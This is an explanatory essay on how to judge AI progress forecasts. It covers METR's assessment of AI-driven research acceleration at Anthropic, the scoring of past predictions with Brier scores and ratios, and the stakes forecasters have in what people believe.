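Experiments need chips, so if a company's researchers work faster but its computing power stays the same, its overall progress speeds up by less than their work does. The table shows how much faster the company would progress, assuming people and computing power can partly replace each other.

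| Average uplift of staff | Computing power counts for one-third | For half | For two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 2.3 |

A company that progresses about twice as fast could have an uplift of 4 or 12, depending on how much computing power matters. The last column uses Ho and Whitfill's weight.

### What staff report

In informal Slack polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The Indian Express reports that this was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the company's.

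METR (2026) tried to ask a better question in its own survey in May. It separated "speed" (how much less time tasks take) from "value" (how much more people produce of what they, their team or their managers would find valuable). Respondents estimated that AI multiplied their speed by about 3 and their value by between 1.4 and 2. The two can differ because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. An engineer who makes a chart in one hour instead of ten works ten times as fast but adds almost no value if nobody needed the chart.

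An earlier Anthropic survey reported an average fourfold productivity gain. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, expresses doubt that the survey shows a true gain of that size. Its writer says such a gain would radically shorten his AI timelines. He asks Anthropic either to state how much it believes AI has accelerated its staff's work, using a precise definition, or to leave the survey out of its model documentation. He would prefer an outside organisation to question staff, managers and company leaders.

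The polls may still be useful for tracking change. If the same people answer the same question every few months and exaggerate by the same factor each time, their answers will show the right trend even though they overstate the uplift. But the reported uplift will also rise if staff grow more enthusiastic or start using AI for more optional work.

### How much research Claude "leads"

Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Unlike the share of code, this measure covers the whole research process, so it could show AI taking over the work that currently limits automated coding. Benjamin Todd, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extends the trend and projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be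 close to fully automating it by the end of that year.

Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. A model may rate its predecessors' work generously, and outsiders can't re-score the tasks. The share also doesn't show how much faster research goes. If Claude took over 26% of the work and people spent no time supervising it, they could do the other 74% in 74% of the time, a speed-up of 1.35 times, but supervision would reduce that. Anthropic's staff also told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, which this index largely leaves out.

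Extrapolation assumes that the remaining research is as easy to hand over to AI as the first 25% was. Companies probably delegate the most routine work first. If choosing research directions makes up the last third, AI's share could climb quickly to 65% and then stall.

### Controlled trials

A randomised trial avoids relying on self-reports by timing people with and without AI. METR ran the best-known one in early 2025, when 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source software they knew well. METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each task. According to METR's summary, the developers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected to take 24% less time and outside experts had predicted savings of 38–39%. Afterwards, the developers still thought AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

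The models in that trial are long out of date, so the 19% is no longer a useful estimate of uplift. But the participants' misjudgement still shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether AI makes them faster or slower. This doesn't mean that Anthropic's staff overestimate their uplift by the same amount, or that they aren't much faster now.

METR (2026) repeated the trial with newer tools and reported in February that developers were probably faster with AI. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time and new recruits about 4% less, but neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thinks both figures probably understate the speedup. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and METR suspects the keenest AI users are missing from the trial too.

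A trial can considerably underestimate how much time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks on which it helps most. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 70% on the other three. The true saving is 28%, but if she withholds those three tasks, the trial will measure a saving of only 10%. As AI gets better, more people will refuse to work without it and this bias will grow, so trials of this kind are becoming less useful.

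Even a perfect trial of this design would measure only how fast developers complete separate tasks. Measuring the effect on a company's research would require giving whole research teams different models and comparing their discoveries, as the nine economists proposed.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR came closest to measuring a company's progress directly. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small team examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 key staff. The list of data quoted by Zvi includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training efficiency and computing power, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases because it considered it too sensitive.

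METR found that Anthropic's models have gained points on the company's version of the ECI 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval doesn't include uncertainty about the best method of calculation. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this judgment.

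The estimate relies heavily on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express lists three of them, which finished training between July and October. Zvi acknowledges that someone who looks only at public models can argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace otherwise hasn't changed. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

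Repeating the calculation requires dating old and new models in the same way. If a company normally releases a model three months after training it, dating the old models by release and the latest one by the end of training makes 12 months of progress appear to take nine, which is enough on its own to produce an apparent acceleration of 1.33.

METR then used its judgment to estimate that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but it thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. The table shows how much AI alone would have sped up progress under different assumptions. For example, if AI accounted for 80% of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it added 0.72, which gives a factor of about 1.7.

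| Measured acceleration | AI caused half of it | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 | 1.45 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 2.9 | 1.95 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

The factor of 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used in their November forecast is therefore reasonable, but so are much lower and higher factors. A factor of 1.3 would match what some forecasters already expected. For example, Zvi reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for 2026.

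### The redactions and Anthropic's reply

Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR could disclose any removal and whether the report's findings depended on the removed material. Zvi reports that METR submitted about 100 pages and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

The missing material includes METR's analysis of what might slow progress. METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would hold Anthropic back significantly in the next 12 months. It was not confident in this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers can't tell which information changed its view, or how close it came to the opposite conclusion.

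Publishing the redacted evidence might not settle the matter either. METR notes that much of it could plausibly be read in several ways, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it. Other experts who saw the same data might well attribute a share other than 80% to AI.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his post. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said that AI was speeding up the company's research, though it was hard to say exactly how much. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the acceleration would harm Anthropic commercially and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

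This is a good reason to keep research methods secret, but a weaker reason to withhold totals, such as the growth rates of staff and of spending on AI agents, because rivals could not copy a method from them. Another remedy would be to let a second group see the unredacted report and publish only whether it agrees with METR. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would, in the coming weeks, publish its own analysis of the speed of progress. The most useful addition would be a breakdown of the acceleration by cause, with the data for each part, because a second estimate close to 1.9 based on the same index would add little.

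### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also compared Anthropic's earlier public statements with its private evidence. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate, but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. A survey of Anthropic's staff had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

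METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence Anthropic had not published, such as internal test results and monitoring for signs of acceleration. Readers with only the public report could not have judged whether its conclusion was right.

The public and private versions of the next report, in August, differed on how much AI was accelerating research. According to Brinsa, the public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more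 informative than "less than two". METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

"Less than 2" may have been accurate, but it could have meant 1.97 or 1.2. The difference mattered because a factor of 2 is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. When a company reports only which side of a threshold it is on, it's worth asking for the estimate and its range.

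*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) sets out the two conditions for meeting the policy's threshold. Progress must be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation by AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in the prospectus for its planned share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and didn't see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. The dispute is partly about the baseline, since METR's 1.9 compares recent progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic sustained a faster rate than that before AI helped much, its factor under the policy would be lower.

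### Other explanations for the doubling

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano point to higher spending and other inputs as a rival explanation. METR's strongest finding addresses only part of this objection, because it excludes only faster growth in training compute. A company can also hire more researchers, buy better data or give its teams more chips for experiments. METR had figures on staff and on several uses of computing power, and it estimates that all causes other than AI account for only about 20% of the acceleration. But an outsider can't check whether 20% is enough without those figures.

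A faster pace of AI progress isn't by itself evidence that AI is doing the research, because new methods can also speed up progress. For example, three of Epoch AI's measures showed an acceleration, which Epoch AI attributed to the development of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

When Mythos first appeared to be ahead of the trend, Todd suggested that it might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have caught up after lagging on the ECI or increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times as large, and a company can't repeat such an increase with every model. METR's later findings count against the compute explanation, and further strong models make a fluke less likely.

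Catching up remains a plausible explanation. Suppose Anthropic was six ECI points behind the leading company in October 2025 and drew level a year later, while the leader gained its usual 14 points. Anthropic would have gained 20 points, 1.4 times the leader's rate, even though progress at the frontier had not accelerated. METR's figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers, as it would if catching up explained part of the result. The figure would also have fallen if Anthropic used AI better than its rivals did, or if the rivals' best models were still secret.

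In OpenAI's November data, its internal version of the ECI has risen only about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch AI's estimate for the frontier. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's estimate covers some of the same months. So a doubling at one company is not yet evidence of a doubling across the industry.

METR said the earlier period may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate was 20% higher than the one METR used, the acceleration falls from 1.9 to about 1.6.

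Together, these explanations can change the estimate substantially. An evaluator who takes 1.4 as the acceleration and attributes half the increase to AI arrives at 1.2, while one who accepts METR's central figures arrives at 1.7. Both think AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but the second evaluator's estimate of the effect is more than three times as large.

### What a factor of 2 means for self-sustaining improvement

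A speedup factor of 2 describes only one moment, so it doesn't show whether progress sustains itself. To judge that, an evaluator has to know whether AI's own contribution keeps raising the factor.

Some causes of a doubling can happen only once. A research team that goes from using no AI agents to using them all day gains a lot, but it can't adopt them a second time. A company can shift chips to its AI researchers only until it has none to spare. If people still do 30% of the work unaided, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of about 3.3 until AI takes over some of that 30%.

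Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A simplified calculation shows how much difference compounding makes. Suppose that AI progress is now twice as fast as it used to be, and that its speed doubles again each time AI advances by as much as it used to in two years. The first such advance would take about nine months, the second about four, and the third about two, so six years' worth of progress at the old speed would take 15 months. If the speed instead stayed at twice the old rate, the same progress would take three years.

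These two futures will be hard to tell apart at first. In the compounding case, progress would average about 2.5 times the old rate over the first six months, within METR's present interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Over a full year it would average about 3.4 times the old rate, above that interval. A measurement in spring 2027 might therefore do little to distinguish the two, but one in autumn could help much more, provided METR used the same index and baseline.

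The later measurements would also have to separate AI's contribution from other causes of faster progress. If Anthropic doubled its staff and its chips, its acceleration factor could rise from 2 to 3 while AI's effect stayed the same. A rising factor would be much better evidence of self-sustaining improvement if spending on people and experiments had grown no faster than before.

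## Score forecasts whose dates have passed

A forecaster's past forecasts can show whether their current ones are likely to be too early, too late or too confident. Judging this requires a fair way to measure each error and enough past forecasts to tell a consistent bias from chance.

### Forecasts that came with a probability

The usual measure is the *Brier score*, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who gave 90% to an event that didn't happen scores 0.81, and someone who gave it 60% scores 0.36. Evaluators average the scores over many forecasts. Answering 50% to every question gives an average of 0.25, so anyone with a higher average would have done better by always saying 50%.

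Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome gives a forecaster the best (lowest) expected score when she states the probability she believes. If she thinks an event is 70% likely and says so, her expected score is 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²). Saying 100% would raise it to 0.30, and saying 50% would raise it to 0.25.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey in which 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers, made predictions about 2025. Some questions were about whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models.

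| Risk rating | Median probability of a rise | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, from low to medium | 60% | Rose | 0.16 |
| Model autonomy, from low to medium | 65% | Rose | 0.12 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, from medium to high | 30% | Rose | 0.49 |

The average is 0.26, slightly worse than saying 50% each time. If the third rating had stayed at medium, the average would have been 0.12, so three questions are far too few to judge anyone by. A fourth question, about persuasion, never got an answer because OpenAI dropped that category.

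It's also unfair to compare the average scores of people who answered different questions, because someone who predicts only that next year's models will beat this year's can get a score close to zero without knowing much.

### Forecasts without a probability

Most executives don't give probabilities, but an evaluator can still compare the predicted date with the actual one. In 1958, the computer scientists Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. That took 39 years, about four times as long as predicted.

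An evaluator can score a numerical forecast by dividing the actual change by the predicted change. The table gives this ratio for the other questions in the 2025 survey. For RE-Bench, FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified, the starting score includes the results of OpenAI's o3 model. The survey's reference scores were updated several weeks after it opened, so some respondents worked from lower scores.

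| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Share of predicted rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 104% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 56% |
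| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.6% | about 15% |

These shares depend on the starting point. The best score on SWE-bench Verified before o3 was 55%, and measured from there, the actual rise was 78% of what forecasters expected. The starting figure for revenue was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, so even with the right starting figure they would have predicted at most about $19 billion.

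### Forecasts that were too fast

In *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* (1965), Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Sixty-one years later they still can't, so progress has been less than a third as fast as he expected. Slow adoption by employers doesn't explain the error, because he was predicting what machines would be able to do.

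Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. He allowed that it might take ten, but that period has also passed. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. That narrower forecast was more accurate, since AI now matches specialists on some kinds of scan. But his advice was about the whole job, which also includes examining patients and advising other doctors.

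Amodei's forecast about code is harder to score because he didn't specify whose code he meant. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, and that in 12 months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. About seven months later, Ryan Greenblatt checked the claim in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, drawing partly on private conversations with Anthropic staff. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot about the forecast, and the chatbot gave it an F. The two industry-wide figures below are the chatbot's estimates from various surveys, so they are weak evidence.

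| Code counted, autumn 2025 | Share written by AI |
|---|---|
| Code that a few Anthropic teams added to shared software | about 90% |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts that someone ran once | probably closer to 90% than 50% |
| All code that Anthropic added to shared software | about 50% |
| All code at all companies | about 40% |
| Code at all companies that customers end up using | 20–25% |

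Greenblatt concluded that the forecast had probably failed, even on the charitable reading that Amodei meant only Anthropic. Amodei said in an interview that his forecast was "absolutely true" within the company, then qualified this to "many teams".

Greenblatt also worked out a probability that Amodei hadn't stated. A range of three to six months suggests a median of four and a half months, and perhaps a 65% chance of success within six. At 65%, Amodei's Brier score is 0.42. Greenblatt guesses that his own forecast would have given the actual outcome somewhat more than twice the probability that Amodei's did, or at least 70% instead of 35%, for a score of 0.09 or better. But he made this estimate after learning the result, and hindsight can make people remember being more sceptical than they were.

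He expected Anthropic to take 9 to 15 months to reach 90%, which is 30–50% of the pace Amodei predicted. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, claimed that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Fortune (2026). The company's later official figure was over 80%. A year after the original forecast, Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that Amodei's main mistake was oversimplifying, though its writer had expected to laugh at the forecast. Someone who remembered only that Amodei was wrong in September 2025 would have underestimated how soon he would be nearly right about his own company.

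### What "47% of jobs" meant

Frey and Osborne's 2013 estimate that 47% of US employment was at risk is probably the best-known number in this field, and many people remember it as a failed forecast of job losses. In *The Future of Employment*, they calculated it as follows:

1. They took 702 occupations from the US government's database of job descriptions.
2. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 of these by hand as automatable or not.
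3. They trained a statistical model on the 70, using nine features of work that machines found difficult, such as originality, persuasion, manual dexterity and caring for others.
4. The model gave every occupation a probability of being automatable. The occupations that scored above 70% employed 47% of American workers.

Frey and Osborne wrote that these jobs could be automated within an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They said they were not estimating how many jobs would actually be automated. The 47% therefore measures exposure, and only crudely, because it counts a whole occupation as either at risk or not. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) looked at individual workers' tasks instead, since two people with the same job title can do different work. They estimated that 9% of US jobs were highly automatable.

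Official US employment counts show what happened to some of the occupations Frey and Osborne ranked near the top. Total employment grew by about a sixth over the same years.

| Occupation | Probability of being automatable | Approximate change in jobs, 2012–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Telemarketers | 99% | Down by more than half |
| Data entry keyers | 99% | Down by a third |
| Cashiers | 97% | Little change |
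| Restaurant cooks | 96% | Up by more than a third |
| Accountants and auditors | 94% | Up by a quarter |

Anyone who read the 47% as a forecast of jobs lost within ten years was badly wrong. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that the AI tools of the 2010s caused similar fears, but widespread effects on employment have not appeared. The ranking may still be somewhat informative, since the top two occupations did shrink. Automation wasn't the only cause, though, because companies also moved call centres abroad and many people stopped answering calls from strangers.

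Frey and Osborne's own claim is about what machines can do, so a rise in the number of cooks can't refute it. Testing it would require checking whether a machine can now do the work of a cook or an accountant. Their longer period runs until 2033, and language models have probably made the claim about accountants more plausible than it was in 2020.

### Forecasts that were too slow

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median forecast of 14% for the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test based on programming competitions. AI has since scored 33%.

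Ajeya Cotra's forecasts ranked third among those of the 421 people in the 2025 survey. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this forecast was much too conservative. METR had by then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimate's interval was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, but the model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

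We may never be able to tell whether her original forecast was right. METR considers measurements above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable, so they can't establish whether the best model is at 24 hours or 100. A forecaster who expects fast progress should choose a test that can still measure the result if the forecast is right.

Cotra made ten other forecasts in January, a pair in each of five areas. In each pair she gave one milestone about an 80% chance of happening in 2026 and a harder one about 20%. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post in her newsletter, scores them as of 13 August, with two AI models doing much of the checking:

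| Area | Easier milestone (80%) | Harder milestone (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old: done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at a newer game: not yet |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party: unclear | Organise a wedding with 100 guests: clearly not |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film: not yet, but on track | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival: not yet |
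| Game design | Write a simple two-hour game: probably done | Write an excellent ten-hour game: clearly not |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad: done | Write a paper fit for a leading journal: ambiguous |

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had expected, but her probabilities have been more accurate than that suggests. If she is perfectly calibrated, four of the five easier milestones and one of the five harder ones should happen by the end of the year, for an average Brier score of 0.16. On the August results, her average is also 0.16 if the mathematics paper doesn't count and all unclear milestones count as not done. It rises to 0.22 if the paper does count, so that one judgment can affect her score as much as a real difference in forecasting skill. By August, AI had settled more than a dozen open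 questions in mathematics, but critics doubted that it could write up the results well enough to publish.

Greenblatt, who showed that Amodei's forecast was too fast, may have underestimated the speed-up from AI. Thezvi reports that he expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, which is well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. But METR's estimate is uncertain and includes causes other than AI, so his forecast could still turn out to be close. Lifland and colleagues' models had all given less than a 4% chance to AI speeding up progress as much as they think it has. If they are right about the speed-up, even a forecast of 4% scores 0.92, which is among the worst scores possible.

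A writer for Redwood Research made a smaller error of the same kind. Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* records that he first expected progress in 2026 to be slightly slower than in 2025, then changed his forecast to considerably faster.

One bad input can spoil a long forecast. Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines predicted spending on computing power well, but it assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, when the actual improvement was about 200%. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second. In a retrospective that a reader quotes below a copy of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the blogger Scott Alexander traces the error mainly to a single paper about image recognition, a field where researchers had already found most of the easy improvements.

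### How the AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, made dated predictions for the rest of that year. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), its forecasters compared those predictions with what had happened by early 2026. They estimated how fast each quantity had grown relative to the scenario. Overall, growth was about 65% of the predicted pace, and they judged most of the descriptive predictions to be on pace.

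The forecasts varied widely in accuracy. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year, but it rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted increase.

A slower pace delays all the later events. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, beginning about 21 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, the 21 months become 32, and this stage runs from late 2027 to mid-2029. The forecasters then moved this stage to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

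In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate to 70–90% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the same stage would start between March and October 2027 if growth did not slow.

The main weakness of these grades is that the people who made the predictions also made many choices in scoring them:

- They chose the weights. They averaged by category to get 65%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75%, or 84% if they take the median, because seven of the 15 concern computing power and most of those were on pace.
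- They chose which trajectory to test. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in one version of their model, but at 66% of the pace in the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.
- They decided what vague words meant. The scenario described models that companies "frequently" update, which the forecasters counted as correct. One reader had taken this to mean daily or weekly updates and would have given it a B or B-minus.

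The forecasters deserve some credit for publishing a spreadsheet of every item and preferring the less flattering average. Their grade for uplift may be too harsh. In a comment at Second Thoughts, a newsletter that had discussed the grades, one of them explained that this grade was low mostly because they had revised their estimate of how much AI helped at the start. Suppose they had predicted that uplift would rise from 1.3 to 1.5, and later decided that it had risen from 1.1 to 1.3. The increase would match their prediction, but measured from the original starting point of 1.3, it would count as no progress.

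Outside graders also disagree with each other. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that nearly all the events the scenario placed in August 2025 had happened by the end of September, one month late. That is more than 80% of the predicted pace, though predicting August from April is fairly easy. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the scenario greatly overestimated the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. He objects to the choice of measure, so a more careful calculation with METR's data wouldn't answer his objection.

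None of these grades applies directly to the forecasters' own median dates. Those dates were later than the scenario's, so progress could be slower than in the scenario and still match what the forecasters believed.

### Which forecasts get scored

Until an event happens, a forecast of its date can fail only by being too early. Suppose 100 people each name a year between 2025 and 2045 for the automation of most office work. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2026, only the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 can be scored, and all of them were wrong. Readers would see a 100% failure rate, even if the other forecasts turn out to be excellent.

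*Situational Awareness* (2026) grades a 2024 essay of the same title that predicted AGI by 2027. Two years was too short to settle most of the essay's eight major predictions. The grader considered three on track, four open or too early to grade, and one clearly wrong, the prediction that open-source models would fade. It would be equally misleading to count only the settled prediction and report one failure out of one, or to count the on-track predictions as successes and report three out of four. The grader stated in advance what evidence would change each verdict, which makes it harder to adjust the standard later.

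People also remember forecasts that make a good story, such as Hinton's about radiologists, and forecasters like to mention their successes. *AI 2027* lists "previous forecasting successes" among its foundations. Readers can correct for this by asking for a forecaster's full record, including the failures.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, publishes such a list. It made 69 forecasts between 2018 and 2025 and, by its own count, had 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial hits. But the forecasts came without probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether 48% is good. It would be impressive if each forecast had seemed to have a one in ten chance of coming true, but poor if most experts had thought them very likely.

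Even a complete list of forecasts can contain less evidence than its length suggests, because the forecasts may depend on the same thing. If ten unrelated forecasts each have an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 11%. If all ten depend on whether AI companies keep improving their models, that chance could be close to 80%, and a perfect record would be little more evidence of skill than one correct forecast. The five benchmark forecasts in the 2025 survey have this problem, since the same few companies produced nearly all the best scores.

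### Whether errors on jobs and benchmarks point the same way

Simon and Hinton expected machines to take over human work too soon, and so did readers who took the 47% figure as a forecast of job losses. Employers in the World Economic Forum's surveys expected more automation by 2025 than they later thought realistic. On benchmarks, recent forecasters have more often underestimated progress. SWE-bench Verified is an exception, and on two of the survey's five benchmarks the median forecast was almost exactly right.

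Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's version of this pattern, in which models become more impressive at the rate optimists expect, but more useful at the rate sceptics expect. Revenue doesn't fit this pattern, because even people who were already very optimistic about AI predicted only half the actual amount. Companies evidently found AI useful enough to pay for, whether or not they needed fewer workers.

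The comparison is also uneven. The failed forecasts about jobs are famous ones, some decades old, while the benchmark forecasts cover a period of unusually fast progress. Most forecasts that AI will hardly affect employment have deadlines that haven't passed, so few can be scored yet. If AI explains much of the fall in hiring of young people in jobs exposed to it, some of those forecasts will turn out to have underestimated how quickly AI would affect employment.

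Still, the record is a reason to adjust each part of a forecast separately. Suppose someone predicts that AI will be able to do most office tasks in 2028 and that half of entry-level jobs will be gone two years later. A reader who has looked at past errors might move the first date to 2027 but allow six years instead of two for the job losses, which puts them in 2033. Amodei's forecast of job losses has the same two parts, the arrival of the AI and the time companies take to adopt it. Past errors give more reason to doubt that he allowed enough time for adoption than to doubt that the AI will arrive.

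## Allow for what the forecaster stands to gain

Almost everyone who publishes a forecast about AI stands to gain or lose from whether people believe it. Readers can allow for this by estimating how likely a forecaster would be to make the same claim if it were false. This works better than ignoring every forecaster with a stake, which would leave almost nobody to consult and exclude the people with the best information.

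### Who gains from which forecast

The financial stakes can be very large. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, and that its market value reached about $2 trillion that day. At that value, news that lifts the share price by 1% makes shareholders about $20 billion richer.

| Forecaster | Gains from predicting fast or large change | Gains from predicting slow or small change |
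|---|---|---|
| AI companies | Investors and customers expect more of the product, and ambitious researchers want to join | Voters are less afraid, and governments have less reason to regulate or tax AI |
| Chip makers | Customers order more chips | Governments have less reason to restrict AI |
| Banks that sell shares in AI companies | Investors pay more for the shares | The companies face less political risk |
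| Consultancies | Clients pay for advice on adapting | Little |
| Non-profits that study AI risk | Donors see an urgent problem | Officials who dislike alarm take them more seriously |
| Critics of AI | Little | Readers who doubt AI keep reading them |

Most forecasters have something to gain whether their forecasts are alarming or reassuring. When Amodei warns that AI could do the work of half of all entry-level office staff, an employer may hear that Claude would save it a lot of money, but the warning also gives a government a reason to tax Anthropic. CBS News reported in 2025 that some people in Silicon Valley accused him of exaggerating the risks to help his business, and that he called his concerns genuine. If he had said that AI would eliminate few jobs, critics could have accused him of calming the public to help his business, so this motive can't be used to tell which forecast is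 false.

A bank's interest also doesn't determine what its staff will say. Goldman Sachs helped run Anthropic's share sale, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Its economists expect AI to displace up to 9% of US workers, while its chief executive, David Solomon, wrote in the *New York Times* that he saw no reason the country would stop creating new jobs in response to disruption, as Rogelberg reports. A forecast of 15 million displaced workers might help sell AI shares, because it implies that firms will pay a lot for AI, but it might also alarm politicians.

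### Evidence from share tips and drug trials

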